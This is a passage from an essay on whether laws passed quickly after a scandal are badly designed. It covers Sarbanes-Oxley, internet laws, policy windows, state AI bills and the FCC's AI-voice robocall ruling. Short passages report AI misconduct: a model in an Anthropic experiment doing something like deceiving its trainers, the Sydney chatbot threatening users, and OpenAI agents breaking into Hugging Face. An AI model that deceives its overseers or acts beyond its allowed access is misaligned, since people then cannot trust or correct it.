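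Senate Republicans resisted the bill in committee, then helped speed it through. According to Romano, they thought it politically dangerous to seem obstructive. Senator Phil Gramm, a reluctant supporter, said that "it's hard to argue logic in a feeding frenzy".

The table is weaker evidence of carelessness than it looks. Romano concedes that much of the research was not available to Congress in 2002. She argues only that enough existed on audit committees and auditors' services to give lawmakers pause. Sarbanes-Oxley passed less than a year after the event that prompted it, but most of its ideas were not invented in a hurry. Congress had considered separating auditing from consulting in the 1970s, and Arthur Levitt, then chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), had fought for a wider ban in 2000.

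The ban on loans was the exception. It had not featured in recent policy discussions, and the committee's text had only required companies to disclose such loans. Two senators replaced that requirement with a ban through a floor amendment, which the Senate adopted without debate. Lawyers then worried that the wording also covered ordinary arrangements, such as certain life insurance policies that companies help to pay for. Under the six design questions, this is a fault of coverage, and it arose in the only one of the four provisions that was new on both clocks. One clause proves little, but this is the kind of error we would expect if haste makes bad law.

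Spence and Prentice (2007) criticized Romano's view, borrowing her phrase for the title of *Sarbanes-Oxley as Quack Corporate Governance* and disputing what they called the received wisdom about the Act. Brown (2006), another of her critics, accepted in *Criticizing the Critics* that the drafting was uneven and that Congress had not vetted the Act in the usual way, but he thought it had improved how companies were run. He attributed the ferocity of the attacks to scholars' belief that company law works best when states compete to offer it.

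The broadest assessment, *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014), reviewed more than 120 studies. Financial reporting seemed to have improved, but the research could not establish that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act was the cause. The Act's direct costs were substantial and fell hardest on small companies, though they declined over time. The review found the research inconclusive on whether the Act did more good than harm overall.

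Coates and Srinivasan also described how regulators had repaired the most hated part of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Section 404 makes a company pay its auditor to check its internal controls, the procedures that are supposed to prevent theft and fraud. Congress had created a board to write the detailed standards, and the board relaxed them in 2007 after loud complaints. Most respondents to an SEC survey said the changes mattered, cutting costs by a quarter or more each year. Coates and Srinivasan argue that this flexibility was part of Congress's design. Regulators were thus able to correct this part of a "feeding frenzy" law quite well.

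Before 2002, stock exchange and SEC rulebooks set the rules on audit committees and auditors' services. Romano points out that moving these rules into a statute, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, made mistakes harder to undo. She therefore wanted Congress to include a mandatory later review in any emergency law.

### Two internet laws

The Communications Decency Act of 1996 is a clearer case of a hurried law that was badly designed. Senator James Exon, a Nebraska Democrat, wanted to keep online pornography away from children. In June 1995 the Senate voted 84 to 16 to add his proposal to a large telecommunications bill, which President Clinton signed the following February. The Act made it a crime to send "indecent" material to anyone under 18 over the internet, or to display "patently offensive" material where a minor could see it.

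In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down two provisions of the Communications Decency Act as they applied to indecent speech. Congress had not defined "indecent", and the Court thought the provisions might cover serious discussion of birth control or prison rape. The Act excused websites that checked visitors' ages, for instance by credit card, but most non-commercial sites could not afford to. Both the coverage and the exceptions were therefore badly designed. The Court also noted that Congress had held no hearings on the provisions before adopting them.

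Section 230 of the same Act weakens this apparent support for the haste view, because the same Congress passed it during the same moral panic and in about the same amount of time as the other half. The section protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. The House approved it by 420 votes to 4 in August 1995, five weeks after its sponsors introduced it. It survived *Reno* and became one of the legal foundations of the American internet industry. Many people now think it protects platforms too much, but its central rule was clear enough for courts to apply for decades.

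Congress returned to section 230 in 2018 with the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act, known as FOSTA. Its main target was Backpage, a classified advertising site that Senate investigators had accused of knowingly helping sex traffickers. FOSTA removed some of the protection section 230 gave websites and made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. The House passed it by 388 votes to 25 and the Senate by 97 to 2.

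The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in 2021 that federal prosecutors had charged the new offence created by FOSTA in one case and that no court had awarded a victim damages under the law. Justice Department officials said that the offence was still fairly new and that prosecutors had succeeded with older charges, such as racketeering and money laundering. The government had seized Backpage five days before President Trump signed FOSTA.

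An unused offence can still change behaviour. Craigslist, another classified site, closed its personal ads section within days of the Senate vote because it feared liability. This suggests that some of FOSTA's effects fell on services outside its main target, while its criminal provision added little to what prosecutors could already do.

Lack of time does not explain those faults very well. Committees in both chambers had held hearings during 2017, and the Justice Department warned the House before its vote that part of the bill raised a serious constitutional concern and that one amendment would make some prosecutions harder. Congress knew this and still passed the bill by a huge majority. A better explanation is that members wanted credit for acting and were afraid to oppose the bill, since few wanted to explain a vote that political opponents could describe as helping traffickers.

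### Is speed the cause?

The most direct test would be to take a large sample of laws, record how long each took from first introduction to passage, and check whether the quick ones needed more amendments, lost more court cases or ended sooner. Neither Romano nor Kuran and Sunstein did this. They started with episodes of alarm and worked forwards, so their cases include no slow laws on similar subjects for comparison.

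Such a test would be hard to interpret even with good data. A law can be amended because it was faulty, because circumstances changed, or because somebody was monitoring how it worked. Sarbanes-Oxley would score worse on a simple count because regulators relaxed section 404, although the power to relax it may have been one of the Act's better features. Laws passed after shocks also tend to deal with new or contested subjects, on which lawmakers would make mistakes at any speed.

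Comparing provisions within one statute avoids some of these problems, since they share a Congress and a crisis. In Sarbanes-Oxley, the loan ban added late on the floor had a more obvious drafting fault than the rules that people had argued over for years. In the Communications Decency Act, two provisions passed at similar speed but had very different results. Two statutes are far too few to settle the matter, but they suggest that the time spent on a particular text may matter more than the date of the vote.

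Romano's own history also weakens the link between haste and bad law. She compares Sarbanes-Oxley with a 1921 law on trading in grain futures, which are contracts to buy or sell grain at a later date. Witnesses cogently explained to Congress why the bill misunderstood the market, but Congress passed it anyway. She also thinks the federal securities laws of the 1930s missed the causes of the Depression, even though they followed years of crisis and lengthy Senate hearings. If she is right about all three, the common factor is a public demand for action that outweighed what the hearings found. The economist Oliver Hart (2009), in *Regulation and Sarbanes-Oxley*, likewise traced the Act to the public's need for a response to a crisis rather than to sound principles of regulation.

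The four parts of the argument are therefore unequally supported. Fear of opposing is the best supported, because doubters on Sarbanes-Oxley left public evidence that they gave way. But much of this testimony comes from people on the losing side, who may prefer to think that pressure beat them. Lack of information is well documented as a fact about procedure, because nobody disputes that the Senate adopted the loan ban without debate. Its effect on the quality of laws is less certain, because section 230 was passed under much the same conditions as the indecency rules.

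Some statistical evidence from Italy supports the idea that politicians pass laws to get credit for acting. *From Weber to Kafka* (Gratton, Guiso and colleagues, 2021) models politicians who pass laws to look like capable reformers when voters can't easily judge the results. It finds that Italy produced significantly more poor-quality legislation after its politics became unstable in the early 1990s. Because the paper examines political instability rather than alarm after a scandal, it supports the idea about politicians' incentives more than the claim about haste.

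The least well supported of these criticisms is that hasty laws focus too narrowly on the event that prompted them. Kuran and Sunstein show that a vivid case can distort people's sense of a risk, but after Enron, advocates used the alarm to pass proposals that, in Romano's view, had little or nothing to do with the company's failure. Congress also revived a stalled campaign finance bill after the scandal, though nobody claimed that political donations had brought Enron down.

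## The view that brief windows let good laws through

After Enron, advocates used the public alarm to pass proposals that had been around for years. Romano counts this against the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Others think good laws often get through this way, because a legislature that ignores a sound proposal in quiet years may pass it within a month when voters are angry. If they are right, it is hard to judge how much thought went into a law from how soon after the shock it passed.

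### Softening up

Kingdon used the term "softening up" for the long process in which specialists develop ideas in the years before a policy window opens. In a passage that the University of Utah's *Garbage Can* quotes, he compared their ideas to molecules floating in the primeval soup before life began. Someone proposes an idea, a legislator turns it into a bill, others react, and the drafters amend it and propose it again. Many ideas fade, and specialists recombine old ones more often than they come up with wholly new ones.

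Softening up can improve a proposal's text, because critics find its errors while little is at stake. It also makes the proposal familiar, so a duty that sounded extreme at the first hearing may sound ordinary by the fourth, but familiarity doesn't make a law better designed.

Cairney (2017) argues in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* that this work has to come before the shock. In *The opening of a policy window*, Crossley (2022) quotes a policy analyst in Kingdon's book who compared advocates to surfers who must be "ready to paddle when the big wave comes along". A fast vote may therefore come at the end of a slow process, as it did for the DEFIANCE Act and, to some extent, for the Take It Down Act, a 2025 law on intimate images that followed earlier bills.

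Ideas for regulating the most powerful AI systems have also gone through some softening up. In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published a model bill that included emergency powers for the government to deal with imminent AI threats, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *RTFB*. That year the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, recommended assessing and licensing the most advanced systems before release. In late 2026 Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The resemblance doesn't prove that Schiff's staff used the institute's ideas, but those ideas were already available to them.

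### Who wins when few people watch

Pepper Culpepper, a political scientist at Oxford, gives a different reason to welcome public attention. His book *Quiet Politics and Business Power* is about the rules on corporate control (who may buy and sell companies) in Europe and Japan. Its main finding, as stated in *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (Culpepper, 2010), is that the more the public cares about an issue, the less managers' organisations can dominate the rules on it.

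Takeover rules are complicated, and neither voters nor reporters usually care about them. A politician who spent a year mastering them would gain few votes and have to fight the managers. Parties of the left and right therefore tend to defer to business. Culpepper (2012), in *The Noisy Politics of Executive Pay*, notes that Social Democrats in Germany, France, the Netherlands and Sweden readily switched their positions on how companies should be governed. Governments also like to hand technical questions to expert committees, many of whose members are managers or people appointed by firms.

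Public attention upsets this arrangement because politicians can then win votes by opposing business. Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, points to Switzerland, where a united business lobby lost popular votes on immigration and executive pay. But when Swiss voters considered an inheritance tax, business associations persuaded much of the press that it would put small firms out of business, and opinion swung against it. Culpepper also thinks attention helps the weaker side only if people see the same news, which they increasingly don't.

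If Culpepper is right, industry has more influence over a bill in quiet years. A bill that spends three years in committee may lose its vague definitions, but it may also lose its deadline and its fines because the industry disliked them. Of the six design questions, strong public attention might improve a law's answers on duty and enforcement but weaken those on coverage and exceptions, since the companies that lose influence also know the most about the products. This is an inference, because Culpepper studied who gets the rules they want, not how well the rules are drafted, and he did not study AI.

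The Senate's recent AI talks fit his account fairly well. Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of the Commerce Committee negotiations in September 2026, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups worried that the talks would let the industry police itself. Attention stayed high through the autumn. By December, Congress had three serious proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues called that a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. The proposals have become tougher, but Congress has not passed any of them.

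### The cost of waiting

While a legislature holds out for a better bill, the harm continues, and the better bill may never pass.

Suppose a quick law would prevent a share *q* of some harm, starting now. A careful law would prevent a larger share *p*, but would start *T* years later and would pass only with probability *s*. Over *H* years, the quick law prevents *qH* years' worth of harm, and the careful one prevents *sp*(*H* − *T*) on average.

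Suppose a quick law would prevent 60% of the harm each year, and a careful one would prevent 90% but take two years longer to pass. Over ten years, the quick law would prevent 6 years' worth of harm, and the careful law would prevent 7.2 if it passed. Waiting is therefore better only if the careful law has more than an 83% chance of passing. If the quick law would prevent only 30% of the harm, waiting is better when that chance is above 42%.

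If the legislature passes the 60% law now and fixes it after four years, it prevents 2.4 years' worth of harm before the fix and 5.4 after. The total of 7.8 beats the careful law, even if the careful law is certain to pass. But a weak law can also use up the pressure for a strong one, and then the repair never comes. The formula also leaves out any harm that the quick law itself does, such as removing lawful pictures.

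We rarely know *s*, but it is often low. Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act on AI before the November elections was all but gone by mid-September. Two weeks later, the bipartisan Senate talks had stalled, according to their *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). The Future of Life Institute warned in 2024 that leaving AI to Senate committees could delay a law until it was too late to help.

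In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that governments should build their capacity to deal with advanced AI before the risks are unmistakable, because by then the best time for a proportionate response will probably have passed. That capacity would make a later law quicker to write and easier to get right.

### What officials learn from disasters

If shocks produce good laws, we should expect officials to learn from the shocks. Birkland has long studied whether they do, and his evidence is mixed. Reiners (2007), in *Review of Lessons of Disaster*, notes that Birkland distinguishes policy change from policy learning, which requires people to take in new information. A government can therefore make large policy changes after a disaster without learning anything from it.

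Birkland, in *Can Investigations of Disasters Go beyond Rhetoric to Yield Meaningful Lessons?*, sorts official responses into five patterns:

| What happens after the disaster | Birkland's example |
|---|---|
| Policy changes abruptly, with little or no attempt to learn | The USA Patriot Act, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 |
| An incomplete investigation states the obvious or protects officials | The White House report on Hurricane Katrina |
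| Policy changes, but not in the way investigators recommended | The Department of Homeland Security, set up two days before the 9/11 commission |
| A careful investigation leads to no change | Some aviation safety inquiries |
| A careful investigation leads to sensible change | The inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 |

Only the last pattern is the ideal. The Columbia inquiry led NASA to inspect heat shields much more closely and to protect the shuttle's wings from falling foam. Birkland calls the reports in the first three patterns "fantasy learning documents" because officials write them largely for show. He thinks these patterns are common, but the table doesn't show how common. An agency that owns its spacecraft can also act on a report more easily than Congress can regulate an industry.

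American law on floods, hurricanes and earthquakes is a more complicated case. Experts have long argued that governments should fund mitigation, meaning steps taken before a disaster to reduce damage, such as better building codes. Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster* traces how this idea slowly entered federal law. The Stafford Act of 1988 created a mitigation fund, set at 10% of certain repair spending, and Congress raised the share to 15% after the Midwest floods of 1993. Yet the money still became available only after a disaster, whereas the experts wanted it spent beforehand. In 2000, Congress created a fund for mitigation before disasters.

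The design had the wrong trigger for twelve years, and the burst of attention in 1993 did not change it. The experts eventually got much of what they wanted. But from 1988 to mid-1996, government spending on mitigation under the fund was less than 2% of spending on general disaster relief. Birkland concluded that officials had not changed their behaviour, because voters reward generous relief far more than prevention.

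### Counting on warning shots

In debates about AI safety, a warning shot is an AI accident bad enough to alarm people but mild enough to leave time to respond. People who count on warning shots argue that governments seldom act on forecasts but do react to visible failures, so after an accident a request for regulation would seem ordinary rather than speculative. Stefan Torges, commenting on an essay by Holly Elmore, thought research on punctuated equilibrium gave this some support. He pointed out that ChatGPT had set off a flurry of policymaking, though not much of it lasted.

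Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to pause the development of the most powerful AI. In *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry*, Elmore (2025) objects to hoping for disasters at all, and doubts they would work without preparation. She imagines an AI that controls intensive-care machines and kills several thousand patients. One hospital blames a power cut and another a bad software update. By the time investigators find the real cause, most people have moved on. She argues that a shock can work only if people already know what such an event would mean, recognise it quickly, and see what to do next.

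Her scenario is invented, but she also cites a real failure. AI safety researchers had long said that a model deceiving its trainers would be a reason to stop. When an Anthropic experiment found a model doing something like that, experts argued over whether it counted. The pseudonymous writer Gwern similarly called a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation" when discussing Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that threatened users in 2023. Some people thought Sydney's behavior was dangerous, while others thought it was a funny bug that Microsoft could patch.

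*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, lists eight conditions for a useful shock. One is that a well-formed policy with well-placed advocates already exists, because otherwise lawmakers will choose whatever is ready and looks easy. The essay grades possible disasters on the other conditions but omits this one because it depends on the advocates, not the event. It also compares two cyberattacks. In 2015, hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security world noticed. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline was less sophisticated, but it caused fuel shortages and panic buying, and the White House got involved.

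In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Within days of the news, House members Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the means to slow or shut them down, to report incidents, and to preserve evidence. The Homeland Security Secretary could order a shutdown of any system judged capable of "catastrophic harm" (Stan 2026, *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*).

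Lawmakers agreed on what had happened but not on what it meant. At a hearing on 30 September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wanted developers to pay for the damage their systems cause. Other senators worried that slowing AI would give China the lead, according to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. President Trump opposed regulation throughout, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). The break-in quickly produced a bill, but two months later there was still no law. Both Elmore's supporters and critics can cite this case, because the break-in drew attention but advocates had not decided beforehand what it should lead to.

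### When the ready solution is the wrong one

A brief window can let a good law through only if someone already has a draft, the drafter understands the problem, and the wording stays sound despite the rush. Sarbanes-Oxley's loan ban, a late floor amendment, failed the last condition.

Even a well-prepared text may have little to do with the event that gets it passed, and preparation helps advocates of bad solutions as well as good ones. Kingdon wrote that advocates lie in wait for problems "to which they can attach their solutions", a line that Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success* quotes as advice. Birkland sees a danger in this, and cites Vice President Dick Cheney, who used the attacks of 11 September to push for invading Iraq, which had nothing to do with them. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the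 same example as grounds for hope. It argues that the attacks gave officials who already wanted to topple Iraq's government their chance, so a minor AI disaster could do the same for officials who already wanted to ban superintelligence.

The British government's Troubled Families programme, which Crossley studied, shows how this can happen in domestic policy. After riots in English cities in August 2011, the government launched a scheme that December to "turn around" 120,000 families. The figure came from an older survey that had counted families with several disadvantages, such as low income and poor health, but had not measured crime. An official evaluation in 2016 found no consistent evidence that the programme had made a significant difference.

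Kingdon's argument is also in tension with Culpepper's. Softening up mostly happens when few people are watching, which is when Culpepper expects business to get its way. After ten quiet years, a draft may contain no errors but also nothing the industry objected to. Advocates can avoid this by writing their own drafts, but then they go without much of the industry's knowledge.

One rough check on any such law is whether it would have changed the event that prompted it. NASA's closer inspections after Columbia clearly pass. The Kill Switch Act is harder to judge because OpenAI could presumably have stopped its own agents, so a government shutdown order would have mattered only if the company had refused. The bill's other duties, to report incidents and keep evidence, seem better suited to the break-in.

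## The view that opposition and subject matter count for more than speed

One explanation for weak design in fast laws is a lack of opposition. If nobody with money or votes objects to a bill, it can pass in days without anyone having gone through it looking for faults. Fast passage and weak design would then often occur together without one causing the other. People who distrust fast laws and people who welcome policy windows focus instead on time, asking how long lawmakers had or how long a draft had been ready.

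This could mislead us. Suppose a legislature passes 200 laws, half of them against organised opposition. Half of the unopposed laws are badly designed, compared with a fifth of the opposed ones. Speed makes no difference in either group.

| | Fast laws | Of which bad | Slow laws | Of which bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No organised opposition | 80 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Organised opposition | 20 | 4 | 80 | 16 |
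| All laws | 100 | 44 | 100 | 26 |

In this legislature, delaying a bill would improve it only if the delay gave somebody time to organise against it. Someone who saw only the bottom row would miss this and conclude that haste itself makes laws worse.

Opposition also matters on the haste view, which holds that alarm frightens off people who would object in calmer times. The opposition view differs in holding that a bill against faked nude pictures would have few objectors at any time.

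### Who takes part

In 1986 the political scientist William Gormley sorted regulatory issues by their salience and by their technical complexity, meaning how much specialist knowledge people need to take part in the debate. He described four kinds of politics, each with its own participants and typical failures.

| | Low complexity | High complexity |
|---|---|---|
| High salience | Hearing room politics: elected politicians, citizen groups and reporters | Operating room politics: politicians demand action, and experts work out how |
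| Low salience | Street-level politics: junior officials and the people they deal with | Board room politics: businesses and senior officials |

Faked nude pictures are a "hearing room" issue because anyone can understand the harm. How a chatbot should respond to a suicidal teenager is closer to an "operating room" issue. In an earlier article on utility companies, *Policy, Politics, and Public Utility Regulation*, Gormley (1983) expected citizen groups to be effective when issues were not very technical. That fits the prominence of victims and parents in campaigns against sexual deepfakes.

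One law can contain both kinds of issue. Whether to punish someone for publishing a fake is a simple question, but how a platform should find every copy of it is a technical one. If Gormley is right, campaigners will have most influence over the first and companies over the second. But his scheme only predicts who takes part, which doesn't determine whether the law is good.

Lavertu (2013), in *Public Attention and Statutory Delegation of Executive-Branch Policymaking Discretion*, tested a related idea on 247 significant federal laws from 1947 to 1992. He compared how many of each law's provisions left policy decisions to the executive branch with how often Americans named the issue as the country's most important problem in Gallup polls. By one measure, laws on low-attention issues had 48% more such provisions than laws on high-attention issues.

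The difference came mainly from the issues themselves, not from how much attention they got when the law passed. This counts against the idea that a moment of alarm determines a law's wording. Lavertu suspects that legislators spell out the details when they expect the public to keep watching, but he could not confirm this with his data. He measures attention by year across 19 broad topics, so a two-week panic about one app would barely affect the measure.

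### Laws meant to reassure

In *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964), the American political scientist Murray Edelman argued that many laws reassure the general public while organised groups get the tangible benefits. Once the government has acted on a problem that worried them, most people stop paying attention, but companies keep lobbying over the enforcing agency's budget, staff and exceptions.

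On this view, enforcement is weak because that suits both the politicians who wanted credit for the law and the companies that wanted to be left alone. Under the six design questions, a symbolic law would have a firm duty and a large penalty, but nobody would have the money to pursue breaches.

Lavertu describes something similar in the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 banking law that followed the financial crisis. A financial lobbyist estimated that the Act had settled no more than a quarter of the details. The Consumer Bankers Association stopped lobbying Congress well before the Act passed, to prepare for the agencies' rule-writing. A lobbyist for consumers expected public outrage, her side's main advantage, to fade during the rule-writing. Dodd-Frank had passed only after intense lobbying, so a law can leave important decisions for later even when powerful groups have fought it.

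It is hard to prove that lawmakers meant a law to be symbolic. An agency may lack staff because money is short or the law is new. The evidence would be stronger if a legislature created a duty without funding it, learned that nobody was enforcing it, and still did nothing.

### What skipping committees changes

Bills that move fast often skip committees. The political scientists Curry and Lee studied how this affects party conflict, using the histories of 621 important laws that Congress enacted from 1987 to 2016. They scored each law on how closely its drafting followed the traditional committee process, and separately on how open the floor procedure was.

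Laws that skipped committees were no more likely to pass on a party-line vote than laws that went through them. Closed floor procedures made a party-line vote more likely, but among laws with the most closed procedures, 44% in the House and 48% in the Senate still passed with considerable support from both parties.

Members of Congress and their staff told Curry and Lee that leaders avoid committees because opponents can use open sessions to obstruct a bill, and because negotiators find it easier to compromise where lobbyists and activists can't watch. So leaders sometimes skip steps because they expect a fight, whereas the Senate could skip them for the DEFIANCE Act because nobody wanted one. Skipped steps alone therefore don't show whether a bill was contested.

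Curry and Lee measured partisanship, not the quality of the laws, and they concede that the traditional process "can help improve the legislation". Many politicians agree. *Bypassing Congressional Committees* describes a 2013 survey of almost 200 political insiders, including legislators from both parties. Of those who replied, 83% preferred to keep committee deliberation for important and difficult bills. One said committee deliberation would "shine a light on all the problems in the bill".

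Committees may also work on a bill without leaving a public record. In *Just How Unorthodox?*, Reynolds and Hanson (2023) studied bills that Congress had attached to large spending packages, as it did with the 2022 right to sue over intimate images. They found that the specialist committees still controlled which bills were included and helped shape their contents, mostly through informal talks.

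Lopsided votes are common in Congress. In *Non-Party Government*, Curry and Lee (2019) looked at recorded votes on bills that became law between 1973 and 2016. In every Congress, on average more than 71% of the House minority party voted in favour. A unanimous vote goes well beyond that, but broad agreement doesn't by itself suggest panic.

### Why both parties vote for these bills

A bill against sexual deepfakes has an identifiable victim, whom lawmakers can name and invite to testify. Politicians don't want to defend the offender, and no trade association lobbies for people who make such pictures. The bill also places little burden on organised interests if it punishes only the person who made or published the fake. Agreement is harder when any of these features is missing. A duty on platforms to redesign their products gives companies a reason to lobby. When a harm shows up only in statistics,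 such as higher insurance prices for one racial group, lawmakers can't point to a single victim.

State action after 2022 fits this. In Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* (2025), a podcast interview, the political scientist Srinivas Parinandi said that new state protections had centred on deepfakes, doxing (publishing someone's private details to harm them) and other malicious uses. He had expected more rules on issues like health insurers using genetic test results, but had seen hardly any.

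Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, examined how state legislators come to divide over AI. They surveyed 129 legislative offices in 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022. Of those who answered, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI right away than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. But 67% of Democrats preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Only about 2% of the legislators invited took part, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

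They also traced four state laws. One was a 2019 Idaho law on software that estimates how risky it is to release a defendant before trial. The original bill required proof that such tools were free from bias. Some opponents denied that racial bias was a problem, and others doubted that anyone could carry out the test. Legislators removed the requirement but kept a duty to open the tools' documents to the public, and the bill then passed unanimously. The bail industry, which loses business when courts release people without bail, had helped draft the bill.

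In Illinois, both parties supported a 2019 law that made employers notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess video interviews. Two years later, an amendment required some of those employers to report applicants' race. The amendment had no enforcement provisions, but a small group of Republicans voted against it. In Colorado, a 2021 law against discrimination by insurers' algorithms passed on a party-line vote.

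Jacobson and colleagues call light duties such as notice and consent a "lowest common denominator". They suspect that the parties' agreement on them is partly false, because Republicans may accept a mild rule to hold off a stricter one, while Democrats may see it as a first step. In Idaho, agreement and a weaker duty had the same cause, since the amendment that won over the opponents also removed the most demanding part of the bill. The amendment may still have improved the bill, if the critics were right that nobody could do the test.

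Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, studied state AI bills from 2018 to 2022. States under Democratic control were more likely to adopt AI laws, and states with rising unemployment or inflation were less likely to. Across 32 final votes, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to support consumer protection bills, but the parties did not clearly differ on bills to promote AI businesses. Early AI votes were not very partisan, but by 2022 the average AI vote was more partisan than the average vote on other subjects.

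This evidence is early, as the data end in August 2022, before ChatGPT, and Parinandi called the study "already dated" in the interview. Later work points the same way. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Innovation in the US States* covers bills from 43 states in 2023 and 2024, and describes Republicans as favouring growth and minimal rules and Democrats as favouring early regulation. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order calling for a federal law that would override state AI rules but leave state child safety laws in place. We would expect that exception under the opposition view.

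### Predicting the split

Like Kingdon's three streams, this account can fit any result after the fact. It can explain a unanimous vote by saying that the victim was sympathetic and the offender had no allies, and a stalled bill by saying that it must have threatened somebody. The DEFIANCE Act had the same victims, offenders and costs in both chambers, yet it passed one and stalled in the other.

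Colorado's 2022 law on facial recognition is a harder case. In the survey, 51% of Democratic legislators but only 18% of Republicans thought that the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits. A good number of Republicans still supported the bill, which restricted the technology in policing and schools, and a forecast based on the survey would have missed this. Jacobson and colleagues credit the combination of policing with education, the six academics who backed the bill, and the AI developers' failure to win steady support from the technology's users. These explanations are plausible, but they arrived at them after the vote. They also studied only enacted laws, so they could not see which disputes had made other bills fail.

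A bill's subject alone may not determine how partisan it becomes. *Structure of Policy Conflict* (2006) argues that the political process in Washington can turn a complex issue with many sides into a highly partisan one. An issue that looks neutral when a sponsor introduces a bill may look partisan by the time of the vote.

A fair test of this view would sort bills on the day they are introduced, using questions such as whether legislators can name a victim, whether any organised group will defend the offender, whether the bill would be expensive for an industry with lobbyists, and whether it raises a matter on which the parties already disagree, such as race or the size of government. A bill with a named victim and none of the other three features should pass almost unanimously. A ban on publishing sexual fakes of real people is one example. A duty to redesign chatbots for children has equally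 sympathetic victims, but it should meet more resistance because it is expensive for the companies. A duty to test hiring software for racial bias should split the parties. If bills like the ban on sexual fakes often fail, or bills like the hiring software rule often pass unanimously, the view is wrong.

### Where the three views part

The haste view, the window view and the opposition view lead to different expectations on five questions about the AI laws.

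1. Was a law missing, or only enforcement? The window view expects a real gap that specialists had noticed years before. Edelman's argument suggests that older law often covered the conduct already, and that a new statute was cheaper than paying people to enforce the old one. On the haste view, lawmakers may not have had time to check.
2. Do omitted safeguards cause trouble in practice? If haste is the problem, a missing penalty for false complaints, for instance, should lead to wrongful removals. People who trust prepared drafts expect few such cases and quick repairs. The opposition view expects trouble mainly for people without lobbyists, such as those who run small websites, and little of any kind where nobody enforces the law.
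3. Do near-unanimous laws survive in court? The haste view expects many to fail, because members were afraid to raise constitutional doubts. The window view expects a well-tested text to survive. The opposition view expects the result to depend on the subject, with laws on sexual images lasting longer than laws on political speech, which have more determined challengers.
4. Does alarm decide the wording? Only the haste view needs the answer to be yes. The window view expects the wording to be older than the scandal, and the opposition view expects it to reflect who bargained over the bill.
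5. Do slower laws do better? The haste view says they generally do. The window view says it depends on whether anyone used the extra time to improve the text. The opposition view expects little difference between fast and slow laws that faced similar opposition, and it allows that a slow law may be weaker if an industry spent those years bargaining it down.

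## AI-voice robocalls: a ruling made in 18 days

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of the state's voters received a robocall, an automated call that plays a recorded or artificial voice. The voice sounded like President Biden's and told them to "save your vote for the November election", but Biden had recorded no such message. On 8 February the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone networks, ruled that federal law already restricted robocalls with AI-generated voices.

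The ruling took only 18 days, which makes it look like a product of alarm. Investigators left enough documents to tell whether the robocalls exposed a missing law or only weak enforcement.

### A $150 voice

The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) shows how little the scheme required. Steve Kramer, a political consultant with decades of experience, wrote the script and included the word "malarkey" because people associate it with Biden. On the Saturday morning he emailed the script to an acquaintance, who used ElevenLabs software and sent back two versions of the voice about an hour later for $150.

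Kramer then had a calling firm spoof the caller ID, so that recipients' phones showed the number of a former state Democratic Party chair who was leading a campaign to write in Biden's name. He chose that number partly because he expected people to answer a local call. By 7:12 on Sunday evening the firm had placed 9,581 calls.

### What the FCC decided

The ruling interprets the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA), which prohibits calls to homes and mobile phones "using an artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person called has given prior express consent. The Act exempts emergency calls and lets the FCC exempt some others. Congress did not define "artificial" or "prerecorded voice", which left open whether an AI-generated voice counted.

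The FCC explained in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) that a cloned voice is "artificial" because no person is speaking the words. If the software plays recorded clips instead, the call uses a "prerecorded voice". Either way, the caller needs consent, which FCC rules require in writing if the call advertises something.

The FCC also refused to make an exception for software that companies present as the equivalent of a live agent. In 2020 it had decided that the Act covers recorded calls even when a human operator chooses which clips to play, and it applied the same reasoning to AI.

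This was a declaratory ruling, an agency's formal statement of what an existing law already covers. It created no new offence or penalty. Commissioner Anna M. Gomez (2024) wrote in her statement that the Commission "confirms" that the old prohibition includes voice cloning. The FCC's older robocall rules therefore also applied. An AI-voiced message must begin by identifying who is responsible for it, and a sales call must offer a way to stop further calls.

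### Work done before the calls

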